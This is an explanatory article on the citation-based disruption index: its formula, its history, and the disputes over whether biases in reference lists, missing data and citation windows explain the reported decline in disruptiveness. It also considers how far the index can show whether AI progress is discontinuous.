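# Measuring whether AI progress is disruptive or incremental with citation-based indices

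## What is a citation-based disruption index?

A disruption index is a number, calculated from citations, that places a scientific paper or patent on a scale from building up earlier work to displacing it. An ordinary citation count measures how often later papers cite a paper, while a disruption index also depends on whether those later papers cite the paper's own sources. A paper scores as disruptive if later papers cite it without its sources, and as consolidating if they cite both.

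Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the index for patents. Others have since calculated it for tens of millions of papers across science and, recently, for machine learning, where people disagree about whether progress comes in leaps or accumulates gradually. Researchers call the original version the CD index, DI1 or D.

### From a citation network to a score

A citation network is a map of who cites whom. Each paper is a point, and each citation is an arrow from a newer paper to an older one. To score one paper, the focal paper, an analyst takes its reference list and collects every later paper that cites the focal paper, any of its references, or both. As Leibel and Bornmann (2024) explain in their review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics*, these later papers fall into groups that do not overlap:

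- n_i is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and it runs from −1 to 1. There is a handy way to read it as a difference between two probabilities. Draw one later paper at random from all those collected. D is the chance that it cites the focal paper alone, minus the chance that it cites the focal paper together with something from the reference list. The papers in n_k appear only in the denominator, so they can drag a score towards zero but cannot change its sign.

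In an invented example, a paper introduces a new sequence model (a model for ordered data such as text) and cites one older model's paper. Over the following years, 60 papers cite only the new paper, 40 cite both, and 300 cite only the older one. D is then (60 − 40) / 400, or 0.05. The table varies these three counts while holding the total citations to the new paper at 100.

| What later authors do | n_i | n_j | n_k | D |
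|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | 60 | 40 | 300 | 0.05 |
| Nobody cites the two models together | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0.25 |
| Nobody cites the older model on its own | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The older model nearly vanishes from reference lists | 98 | 2 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Authors nearly always cite the two together | 2 | 98 | 10 | −0.87 |

A score near 1 therefore requires almost all later papers to stop citing the predecessor, whether or not they cite the new paper. A score near −1 means that later papers citing either the new paper or its predecessor almost always cite both.

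Real papers usually have dozens of references, and a later paper that cites the original counts toward n_j if it also cites even one of them. Some of those references will be heavily cited, which makes n_k very large. As a result, most scores are extremely close to zero. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, report a median of about −0.0001 for 42 million journal articles. Pasin and Sixt (2023) scored 38.6 million articles in the *Dimensions* database, each with at least ten references, and 95% of them scored roughly 0.03 or lower. The invented sequence model's score of 0.05, though small, would rank in the top 5% of those articles.

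### Where the index came from

*A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (Funk and Owen-Smith, 2017) starts from an old distinction in the study of technology between inventions that make existing products and skills obsolete and inventions that make them more valuable. Citation counts cannot separate the two, since either kind may receive thousands of citations. US patents are good data for building a measure that can, because applicants have to cite the relevant earlier inventions and examiners check the list.

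Their formula looks different from the one above but gives the same answer. For each later patent, let f be 1 if it cites the focal patent and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it cites any of the focal patent's predecessors and 0 if not. Each later patent contributes −2fb + f, which works out to +1 for a patent that cites only the focal one, −1 for a patent that cites both, and 0 for a patent that cites only the predecessors. D is the average of these contributions. (The full version also allows analysts to weight later patents differently; Funk and Owen-Smith mostly weighted them equally.)

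Two of their cases are near opposite ends of the scale. Columbia University's Axel patent covers a way of inserting foreign genes into animal cells and other complex cells. By 2010, nearly 340 later patents had cited it. Only one of them also cited its predecessors, and only 14 patents cited the predecessors alone, for a score of 0.95. A Monsanto patent on a soybean variety that tolerates the company's own weedkiller scored −0.85. It had 150 citations, and all the citing patents also cited the earlier technology. The soybean patent also seems to have increased citations to its predecessors, which rose from an average of 2.44 per patent per year before it to 15.28 after.

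Funk and Owen-Smith stressed two points that later users can easily overlook. Disruption is a matter of degree, with no threshold at which an invention becomes revolutionary. D measures the direction of an invention's influence, not its size, so a patent with five followers can score as high as one with five thousand. They also proposed a second, weighted index that combines direction and size.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) extended the index from patents to science in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that disruption falls as teams grow. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute that result largely to the way D responds to long reference lists, while Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend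 it. In the 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, the team-size pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions, which are relevant to AI, were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings. The database used for the analysis contained only journals.

The index became more widely known in 2023, when Park, Leahey and Funk reported from 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents that average disruption had been falling across science for decades, a finding whose causes other researchers dispute. They illustrated the scale with two papers that both led to Nobel Prizes. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to give physicists a practical way of calculating how electrons behave in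 matter, scored −0.22. Each had more than a hundred citations within five years, so citation counts alone would show that both were successful but not how they differed. Their scores differ because later researchers treated the papers' sources differently. After the double helix, biologists had no further use for Linus Pauling's rival triple helix. Physicists who used Kohn and Sham's method still needed the theorems behind it and cited them, which is why the paper's score is negative even though the work was important.

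The exact values depend on the data. Using a different database, Pasin and Sixt got similar values of 0.60 to 0.63 for Watson and Crick and −0.26 to −0.29 for Kohn and Sham. Lin, Li and Wu got 0.96 for Watson and Crick using the open database OpenAlex.

### Citation windows and AUC

D changes as new citations arrive, so analysts have to specify a citation window, the number of years after publication in which they count citations. CD5 is D with a five-year window. Funk and Owen-Smith chose five years because annual citations to most patents peak within that time, and *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) still uses the same window.

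The score can change a lot with the length of the citation window. In a toy network from Pasin and Sixt, the same paper scores 0.5 after one year, based on two later papers, and 0.2 after two years, based on five. Google's PageRank patent, which covers the original method for ranking web pages by their links, scored 0.16 after five years and 0.37 by 2010, because later inventors took a while to start citing it without its predecessors. Leibel and Bornmann relay advice to wait at least three years, but they also show papers whose scores had not fully settled after fifteen.

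CD5 and DI5 are different indices that are easily confused. The 5 in CD5 is the length of the citation window in years, while the 5 in DI5 is the minimum number of the focal paper's references that a later paper must cite to enter n_j. Ordinary D requires only one. A later paper that cites the focal paper and two of its references therefore counts towards consolidation in CD5 but not in DI5. An analyst can calculate DI5 with any citation window, including a five-year one.

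Researchers usually test whether an index measures anything real by comparing it with human judgement, and they report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). For example, if an index scores a set of Nobel Prize-winning papers and a set of ordinary papers, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Nobel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of Nobel papers above a cut-off score against the share of ordinary papers above it, as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest.

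Lin, Yang and Wu found that D distinguished 511 Nobel papers from 50,000 ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.78. When they used the absolute value of D, so that −0.5 counted the same as 0.5, the AUC rose to 0.89. About a fifth of the Nobel papers have negative scores, and these lower the AUC when prizewinners are expected to rank high. This kind of AUC therefore measures how well an index separates celebrated work from ordinary work, not disruptive work from consolidating work. An older survey comes closer to testing the second distinction. Twenty scholars named papers in their fields that had disrupted earlier work and papers that had extended it. Lin, Li and Wu report an AUC of 0.83 for D against those nominations, which is encouraging, although the panel was small.

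### Three things "discontinuous" can mean in AI

People who call AI progress discontinuous may mean a change in what researchers cite, the replacement of one method by another, or a jump in what AI systems can do. D measures the change in citations. Whether it also tracks the other two has to be tested, and there are reasons to expect that changes in citations won't always match changes in methods, and that changes in methods won't always match jumps in capability.

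Researchers can keep citing a method after they stop using it. A well-known 2014 paper on machine translation by neural networks built on the LSTM, a 1997 design for a recurrent network, which reads a text one element at a time. In 2017 the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, dropped recurrence entirely, but the paper that introduced it cites both the translation paper and the LSTM paper. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses this pair of papers to compare citation indices. Because it cites both, the Transformer paper counts towards n_j when an analyst scores the translation paper, which pushes the score towards consolidation. These citations acknowledge earlier work, but the formula counts them the same way as citations to work that a paper relies on.

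A method could also replace all its rivals and then be cited less because everyone takes it for granted. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, recall the sociologist Robert Merton's phrase "obliteration by incorporation", for ideas that a field absorbs so completely that authors stop citing them.

Researchers can measure how one method replaces another without using D or any citation data. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 23,567 preprints on sequence modelling from 2013 to 2022 and record which type of architecture each one used. The share using recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022. The share using transformers rose from zero to 47%. Few fields can show a clearer case of one method replacing another.

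A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is well above the earlier trend. Its size is most naturally measured in time. If the best score on a test has been climbing by five points a year and then climbs fifteen in a single month, the jump is worth about three years of progress at the earlier rate. Developers might produce a jump without a new method, by training a familiar architecture on far more data with far more computing power. Researchers may also switch to a new method because it is cheaper or easier to train, while capability continues to improve at the earlier rate.

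A forecaster still has reason to want citation data to reveal capability jumps, because tests of AI capability provide only a short and patchy history. The tests tend to be young, and they stop being informative once the best systems approach full marks. Citation data go back many decades, cover every subfield, and can be scored by a fixed rule that doesn't need to be redesigned when systems improve. If capability jumps usually followed papers that displaced their predecessors, a forecaster could count such papers in the past to estimate how often jumps occur. A high score on a recent paper might also work as a leading indicator, a quantity that moves before the event it forecasts.

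A slow index can still be used to count past disruptions, but it is less useful for warning of new ones because it can't be calculated until the citation window closes. As Ustyuzhanin and colleagues point out, nobody could have calculated a CD5 for the 2017 Transformer paper until the second quarter of 2022, the year in which Transformers reached that 47% share.

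## How far do the scores reflect reference lists, missing data and time windows?

Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that average CD5 fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010. In the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero, and in the social sciences from 0.52 to 0.04. Critics have since argued that much of this decline comes from how authors write reference lists and how databases record them. The same faults would affect other comparisons of D between periods, such as one of machine learning papers from 2005 and 2020.

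### Longer reference lists

Citation inflation is the growth in the number of papers and in the length of their reference lists. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) reports that in the Web of Science, a commercial citation database, the number of papers has grown by about 3.3% a year and the average reference list by 1.8%. At those rates, the number of citations made each year doubles in less than 14 years. In another database, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

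Their argument that this drags D towards zero takes only a little algebra. Divide the top and bottom of the formula for D by n_i + n_j, the number of later papers that cite the focal paper:

D = B / (1 + R), where B = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j) and R = n_k / (n_i + n_j)

B is the balance between disruptive and consolidating citations, and it always lies between −1 and 1. R is the ratio of papers that cite only the references (n_k) to papers that cite the focal paper (n_i + n_j), and it has no upper limit. Suppose researchers publish P papers a year with r references each. They make P × r citations a year, any of which can go to the focal paper's references, so n_k grows in proportion to P × r. Each later paper can cite the focal paper only once, so n_i + n_j grows in proportion to P. R therefore grows in proportion to r, because the reference list gives later papers r targets to cite, while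 the focal paper is only one.

The invented sequence model scored 0.05 because B was 0.2 and R was 3. If reference lists doubled in length and R doubled with them, its score would drop to 0.029, even though B had not changed.

Negative scores also move towards zero, so they rise. Petersen and colleagues therefore prefer to describe D as converging on zero rather than declining. A fixed citation window doesn't help much, because it reduces n_k and n_i + n_j by similar proportions and so barely changes R.

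They simulated 150 years of citation networks to find out whether longer reference lists could produce a fall as large as the reported one. Each new paper cited an existing one, usually one that was recent or already well cited, then copied some of that paper's references, and repeated this until its list was full. No simulated paper was more innovative than any other. When every paper had 25 references, average CD5 rose slowly. When lists began at 5 references and grew by 1.8% a year, average CD5 fell at about the rate that Park, Leahey and Funk had found in real papers. Capping the lists at 25 references from year 92 turned the decline into a slow rise.

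Longer reference lists could therefore produce the decline on their own. It is harder to say whether they did, because papers may also have become less disruptive over the same decades. A comparison within a single journal avoids that problem. From 2011, *PNAS* published some articles in a longer, online-only format. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared these with the journal's ordinary articles from the same five years, using 18,644 articles in total. The long articles averaged 57 references and the ordinary ones 41, while team sizes and citation counts were nearly the same. The long articles scored slightly closer to zero, and the difference in list length accounted for the whole gap. But the gap was small, and 16 references is a modest difference compared with the growth in lists over the past half-century. At *Nature*,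 the average list grew from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

Huang and Xie describe a second effect of long reference lists, which can push scores below zero. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it will also cite at least one of them, which moves the later paper from n_i to n_j. Across 47 million papers, average D drops steeply as lists get longer. It turns negative at around 11 references, reaches its lowest point near 30 and then flattens out close to zero, where n_k is far larger than the other two counts. The curve has much the same shape for solo authors and large teams, and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. An average paper whose list grew from 9 references to 23 would go from a positive score to a negative one.

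Huang and Xie also measured how much of this curve comes from the numbers of references and citations alone. They shuffled the citations so that each paper kept almost exactly its original number of both but was linked to different papers. Shuffling removes any information about which papers displaced which. D still fell by 0.0141 between the shortest reference lists and the curve's lowest point, compared with 0.0165 in the real network, so about 85% of the drop remained.

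In a shuffled network, average D does not change sign. It stays positive because hardly anyone cites a paper together with its references, which keeps n_j close to zero. The negative scores of real papers must therefore come partly from researchers' habit of citing papers alongside their sources, even if long reference lists give them more chances to do so.

Lin and colleagues dispute the basic pattern. In 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015, they found no consistent trend in D with list length among papers with the same number of authors. They don't explain why Huang and Xie's curves fall so steeply at every team size. Differences between the samples may be part of the reason. Huang and Xie included publications other than journal articles, and much of the slope in their data comes from papers with short lists. Until someone runs both analyses on the same papers, the safest comparisons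 are between papers of similar age with lists of similar length.

### Papers with no recorded references

A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. With no references on record, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so n_j and n_k are both zero and D = n_i / n_i = 1. Some of these papers cite nothing, but others have a normal reference list that the database failed to record.

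A small share of records with no references can dominate an average. Suppose that 10% of the records from 1950 have no references and score 1, while the rest average zero. The mean for 1950 is then 0.10. If only 1% of the records from 2010 have no references, the mean for that year is 0.01, a 90% decline with no change in the research.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argue that something like this happened in the real data. Missing references are more common in older records, and correcting for them removes almost the entire decline, according to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either. The title of the team's 2024 preprint called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. When *Nature* published the critique in August 2026, the title made the weaker claim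 that artefacts "can partially drive" it.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' own data are much worse. Works scoring exactly 1 make up 23.1% of the critics' sample, drawn from the open database SciSciNet, compared with 4.3% of the Web of Science sample behind the 2023 paper. The SciSciNet sample contains at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and other items of commentary, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 Curious George picture books. Holst's team had checked 100 SciSciNet papers with no recorded references and found that 93 of them did have references. Park and colleagues found 48 of the same 100 papers in the Web of Science, which had proper reference lists for 45. The 2023 paper had excluded the other three.

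They also defend keeping papers that really cite nothing, since some of these opened new fields. Their examples include Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper on quantum entanglement and Gabor's on holography.

The criticism of the SciSciNet sample seems fair, but 4.3% is still a large share of papers to have the maximum score of 1. Those papers alone add about 0.043 to the average, and Park and colleagues report an average score of 0.040. If both figures describe the same sample, the other papers must average roughly zero.

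A better defence of the decline is to remove or adjust for the suspect records and check whether the decline remains. In the first of two such checks, Park and colleagues took the critics' preferred data and dropped every work without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, more than the shift towards citing older work (13.2 points) and less than the growth in team size (28 points). Percentiles can make a small change look big, because so many scores are close to zero that a tiny change in D moves a paper past many others. Petersen and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier team-size research. Dropping works without references also does not correct for the growing length of the remaining reference lists.

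The other test used regression to estimate the trend over time while holding other factors constant. Park and colleagues used their original data and added the critics' adjustment for works with no references. Predicted CD5 fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They call the fall for papers large because it is close to the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

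However, 0.082 is small compared with the original declines in the raw averages, which were 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. Only about a fifth of the decline remains, though the comparison is rough because the regression also controls for changes in citation practices. This helps to explain how both sides could claim success when *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day. VUB could say that almost all of the decline disappears, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, could say that the decline remains statistically significant. With more than 22 million papers, even a very small decline would be statistically significant.

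Holst's team and Park and colleagues also disagree about how to interpret shuffled networks. The 2023 paper compared each paper's score with its scores in ten shuffled networks and found that real scores fell further below the shuffled ones over time. Holst's team pointed out that average D also declines in the shuffled networks and took this as a sign of an artefact. Park and colleagues answer that a decline is expected because shuffling largely preserves n_k. When they used B, which leaves out n_k, the real average fell and the shuffled average stayed flat.

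The flat line for the shuffled networks is less decisive than it looks, because n_j is close to zero there in every year, which keeps B close to 1. The fall in the real B does show that a growing n_k can't be the whole explanation. But longer reference lists also move papers from n_i to n_j, which lowers B, and B also fell in Petersen and colleagues' simulated networks.

### Truncated and added references in patents

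Patent data lose early references in another way, because a database begins on a certain date and references to anything older drop out. A patent from the first years of the data might have six references, five of them to patents from before the start date, so an analyst sees only one. Few later patents will cite that one reference, so n_j and n_k are small and the score is high. A patent granted thirty years later has a nearly complete list, so its score isn't inflated in this way. Truncation therefore makes scores decline over time even if inventors' behavior doesn't change.

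Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, challenged the patent half of the 2023 result by Park and colleagues. Their correction restores the missing early references, and Petersen and colleagues report that the downward trend then largely disappears. In several areas of technology central to computing and information, disruption increases. The regression by Park and colleagues doesn't resolve the problem, because it adjusts for patents with no references but treats a patent whose list has shrunk from six references to one as normal.

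Patent lists also contain references that the inventor did not choose, because patent examiners search for relevant earlier inventions and can add them. D counts these like any other reference, so each one gives later patents another way to enter n_j or n_k, even if the inventor had never heard of the earlier patent. A consolidating score may then reflect an examiner's view of what is similar, rather than what anyone built on. But examiners have no reason to promote the inventor's other work. Petersen and colleagues suspect that self-citation in scientific papers raises n_j, and suggest that journals could use outside checkers in a similar way.

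### How many studies find a decline?

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete list of studies. It covers 105 studies with evidence about trends over time and reports that the large majority find a decline. The team includes Park, Leahey and Funk, so the survey comes from one side of the debate, although it does include critics such as Macher and Petersen. It lists eight exceptions to the general pattern, including fetal surgery and some AI research.

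Many studies use related databases, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues list 36 that use Microsoft Academic Graph, OpenAlex or SciSciNet. OpenAlex absorbed Microsoft Academic Graph, and the current version of SciSciNet builds on OpenAlex. If early records in one of these databases lack references, many of the studies will have the same flaw.

Studies that don't use citations are more helpful. Bowen and colleagues, for example, analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies in the inventory measured how often new firms displace old ones, or how much new car models resemble earlier ones. Missing references can't affect any of these results. But these studies measure different things. The inventory also includes a decline in the originality of Japanese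 woodblock prints, which is weak evidence about journal articles.

Wu and colleagues also summarise a result by Li and colleagues that avoids one of the problems with averages. Among 41 million papers, the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Growth in n_k can't explain this, because n_k can't change the sign of a score. Longer reference lists still could, by moving papers from n_i to n_j, and so could missing references in the older records. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same over the six decades, so a falling average is compatible with a steady supply of them in a much larger literature.

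### Citation windows and team size

The length of the citation window can also reverse a result. For example, Wu, Wang and Evans claimed that large teams produce less disruptive work, but Petersen and colleagues used a five-year window, controlled for the number of references and citations, and found that D rises slightly with team size.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, repeated that analysis with the same regression and database. With a five-year window, they also found a positive relationship between team size and disruption. The relationship turned negative when they applied the regression to older papers, for which they could count citations over 10, 20 and 25 years. To check whether this was because the older papers were different, they scored one set of 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years. The relationship was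 again positive over five years and negative over twenty. They attribute this to small teams' papers taking longer to attract citations, so that a short window misses much of those papers' influence.

Huang and Xie found that D fell with team size at every time window from 2 to 30 years. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. When they recalculated the scores, D rose with team size at every window. Deleting references is drastic because it removes real predecessors from the calculation, and they present it as a diagnostic test rather than an estimate of the effect of adding an author.

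| Analysis | Adjustment for list length | Citation window | As teams grow, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Xie, original data | None | 2 to 30 years | Falls |
| Huang and Xie, balanced lists | Random deletion of references | 2 to 30 years | Rises |
| Petersen and colleagues | Regression | 5 years | Rises slightly |
| Lin and colleagues | Regression | 10 years or more | Falls |

The analysis can be done in many defensible ways, so it is hard to know how much weight to give any one result. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, addressed this with a multiverse analysis, which fits a model for every combination of the choices on which reasonable researchers differ. They fitted 320 models, combining five versions of the index, from D to DI5, with four citation windows and four yes-or-no choices: whether to control for citation counts, control for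 reference counts, exclude extreme papers, and compare each author's papers only with that author's other papers.

To keep missing references from affecting the results, the analysis included only papers whose entire reference lists were in the Web of Science. That left 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine. As team size increased, disruption fell by a statistically significant amount in 222 of the 320 models, rose significantly in 38, and showed no significant change in the other 60. The specifications of Wu, Wang and Evans and of Petersen and colleagues gave opposite results on the same data, as they had in the original papers.

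The citation window mattered less than other choices. Going from five years to the longest window changed the average estimate less than a quarter as much as comparing authors with themselves did. Replacing D with DI5 also had a large effect. An analyst who varies only the window therefore leaves some more important choices untested.

Leibel and Bornmann then removed the models they thought hardest to justify. They required a window of at least ten years, a control for citation counts, and comparisons within each author's own work. They left the control for reference counts optional because it could hide part of the effect. Small teams might write more disruptive papers because they have fewer sources to draw on. Disruption scores fell significantly as team size increased in 58 of the remaining 60 models, and rose significantly in none.

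This supports Wu, Wang and Evans on the direction of the effect, but the effect is tiny. On average, a paper by seven authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a paper by two. The gap between the median author and an author at the 90th percentile for disruption was about six times as large. A difference between countries, research fields or decades as small as the team-size effect could easily change sign under another reasonable choice of index or controls.

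## What does a high or low score mean?

Complete databases, reference lists of equal length and long citation windows would remove most of the distortions in D, but it would still be a ratio of citation counts, and its connection to scientific progress would still need explaining. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) offer the most developed explanation in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*. They argue that D captures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. On this reading, a high score means that a newer answer to a question has replaced the best-known older one, as light bulbs replaced candles. This is a narrower claim than calling the paper innovative, because a paper can be highly original without replacing anything.

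### Displacing the most-cited reference

The argument starts from the same formula as the one about longer reference lists:

D = B / (1 + R)

B is the balance between disruptive and consolidating citations, and it depends only on authors who cite the focal paper. R reflects how many other authors still cite the paper's references but not the paper itself. For the invented sequence model, D is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05.

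Lin and colleagues then look at where the papers in n_k come from and find that a few references on any list receive most of the citations. In 1,000 randomly chosen papers, which had 29 references on average, the number of citations to the r-th most-cited reference was roughly proportional to 1 / (r + 1.4)². On that curve, the second most-cited reference gets about half as many citations as the first, and the tenth about 4% as many. On average, the top reference received 40% of all citations to the list.

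Let b be the number of citations to the top reference divided by the number of citations to the focal paper. If the top reference has 40% of the citations, the whole list has 2.5 times as many as the top reference, so R can be at most about 2.5b. It is usually lower, because a later paper that cites three of the references adds three to the citation total but only one to n_k. The final formula from Lin and colleagues drops the 2.5 without explanation:

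D ≈ B / (1 + b)

The approximation is reasonable if nearly every paper that cites the lesser references also cites the top one. Otherwise it can make scores up to two and a half times too large. The invented paper has only one reference, which 340 later papers cite, so b is 3.4 and the approximation gives 0.045.

Most papers score close to zero because their b is large. Across 22 million articles with at least ten citations, the median b is 119, and only about 1% of the articles have more citations than their top reference. By this formula, a paper with a strongly disruptive balance, B = 0.5, scores 0.25 if it has as many citations as its top reference, 0.045 if the reference has ten times as many, and 0.005 if the reference has a hundred times as many.

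*Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (2019) treats this as a defect, since the fame of a paper's references can affect its score more than how later authors use the paper. Lin and colleagues think it makes D good at finding historic papers, because a paper can get a high score only by rivalling a very well-known predecessor. They recommend B for comparing more ordinary papers.

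A paper's D score can depend heavily on its most-cited reference. In a Nobel-winning experiment in 1995, Davis and colleagues made a Bose–Einstein condensate (a state in which very cold atoms behave like a single quantum object) from sodium, soon after Anderson and colleagues had made one from rubidium. Lin, Yang and Wu scored the sodium paper against each of its references separately. It scored −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, but 0.89 and 0.96 against two papers on trapping atoms, which have about 350 and 150. Its ordinary D is −0.55, close to its score against the rubidium paper alone.

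The rest of the reference list still matters, however, because if the most-cited reference gets 40% of the citations, the others together get 60%. The abstract of the journal version, *The Disruption Index measures displacement between a paper and its most-cited reference*, nevertheless calls the others "negligible".

The top reference also has no special role in determining the sign of D. A later paper that cites the focal paper counts toward n_j instead of n_i if it also cites any of the references, however obscure, so longer lists can lower B whatever the top reference is. Lin and colleagues found that D doesn't vary with list length among papers with similar values of B and b. This doesn't settle the dispute over reference lists, because holding B fixed removes the effect of list length on B, which is part of the dispute.

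### The expert survey

If D measures displacement, its scores should match the judgments of specialists who know which papers changed their fields. In 2019, the researchers who had introduced the index to science interviewed 20 scholars at ten research institutions in the United States, China, Japan, France and Germany. They asked the scholars to name disruptive papers, defined as "punctuated advances beyond previous theory, methods, or findings", and consolidating papers, defined as extensions or improvements.

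The scholars gave 190 responses. The papers they named as disruptive had a mean D of 0.21, in the top 1% of all papers, and those they named as consolidating had a mean of −0.011, in the bottom 13%. The AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.83. The table shows some of the top disruptive nominees listed by Lin and colleagues.

| Disruptive nominee | Its most-cited reference | D |
|---|---|---|
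| Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA (1953) | Pauling and Corey's rival structure (1953) | 0.96 |
| Turing on computable numbers (1937) | Gödel on undecidable propositions (1931) | 0.71 |
| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks (1998) | Milgram on the small-world problem (1967) | 0.53 |
| Blei and colleagues on finding topics in text (2003) | Nigam and colleagues on classifying text (2000) | 0.42 |
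| Nash on non-cooperative games (1951) | Von Neumann and Morgenstern on game theory (1944) | 0.28 |

Twenty people is a small panel, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. If all 190 responses were independent and split evenly between the two categories, a 95% confidence interval for the AUC would run from about 0.77 to 0.89. But responses from the same scholar aren't independent. If each scholar's list carried only as much information as one response, the interval would widen to about 0.64 to 1, which still excludes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

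The prompts are a bigger problem. The interviewers gave each scholar the sodium experiment as an example of consolidating work and, as an example of disruptive work, a 1987 model by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld of how complex systems reach a critical state. Wu, Wang and Evans had used both papers to illustrate D in their 2017 preprint because the papers had similar citation counts but opposite citation patterns.

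Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) argue in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* that a fair test must not label papers using the information from which the index is calculated. The scholars didn't calculate any scores, so the survey isn't circular in that sense. But a physicist who might have called the sodium experiment disruptive had just learned that it belonged in the other category.

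The age of the papers may also partly explain why D scores match the panel's judgments. Five of the nine top disruptive nominees that Lin and colleagues list appeared before 1970, when reference lists were short, and short lists tend to raise D. Turing cited only seven sources. Comparing nominees of similar age, with reference lists of similar length, would be more convincing.

The survey is reasonable evidence that a very high score on a famous paper matches what specialists mean by disruption. But the scholars named papers they considered clear examples, so the survey doesn't help much in deciding whether scores of 0.001 and −0.001 differ meaningfully.

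### Citing as a social practice

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject drawing conclusions about ideas from citations. Researchers cite for many reasons, including to persuade readers or to use a well-known paper as a symbol for a concept. Without an accepted theory of why they cite one paper and leave out another, even a D of 1 might reflect only a change in what authors put in their reference lists. Leibel and Bornmann make the milder argument that D relies on authors citing the work they build on, so citations made for other reasons add noise.

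Authors may cite a review article instead of the studies it summarises, which can raise the review's score even though it has replaced no one's ideas. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) excluded reviews from their analysis in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* for this reason. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that D is higher on average for original research than for reviews.

Larrègue and Gingras ranked countries using the data behind a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, which had linked disruption to younger researchers. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, compared with 34.3% in India and 26.9% in China. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 1,836 publications, and the ten lowest-ranked averaged 27,196.

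Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may have different citing habits or may replace internationally known references with local ones. Missing data could have the same effect if the database covers fewer of the sources these authors cite.

A paper can score 0.33 with only three citations if two of the citing papers don't cite its references, one does, and no other paper cites those references. Deng, Gu and colleagues note in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that highly disruptive papers may have very few citations. This is a good reason not to call every high-scoring paper a breakthrough. It is a weaker objection to D itself, which Funk and Owen-Smith designed to measure the direction of influence, not its size. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by requiring a minimum number of citations.

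The survey is evidence against part of the wider objection, because D would be unlikely to agree with specialists as often as it did if it reflected only arbitrary citing habits. But D could work fairly well for the notable papers the specialists chose and still work badly for the country ranking, which depends on the signs of ordinary papers' scores. A handful of authors can change those signs.

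D is easier to defend as a measure of displacement because that is a narrower claim. Lin and colleagues suggest reading D as a "Displacement Index", conceding that it doesn't measure innovation in general. They still need to show that a paper that replaces an earlier one in citations also replaces its ideas, and their own examples are mixed. Watson and Crick's double helix replaced an incorrect structure, but Turing's paper didn't disprove Gödel's theorems. Later authors who cited Turing without Gödel hadn't necessarily abandoned Gödel's ideas.

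Comparing the subjects of papers provides some support. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that 52% of papers with more than 100 citations and a D above 0.2 shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected if fields were random. But researchers mostly cite work close to their own, so almost any group of papers would exceed that baseline. Nearly half of these papers also shared no field with the work they had supposedly displaced, although the classification has 292 fields and may separate closely related work.

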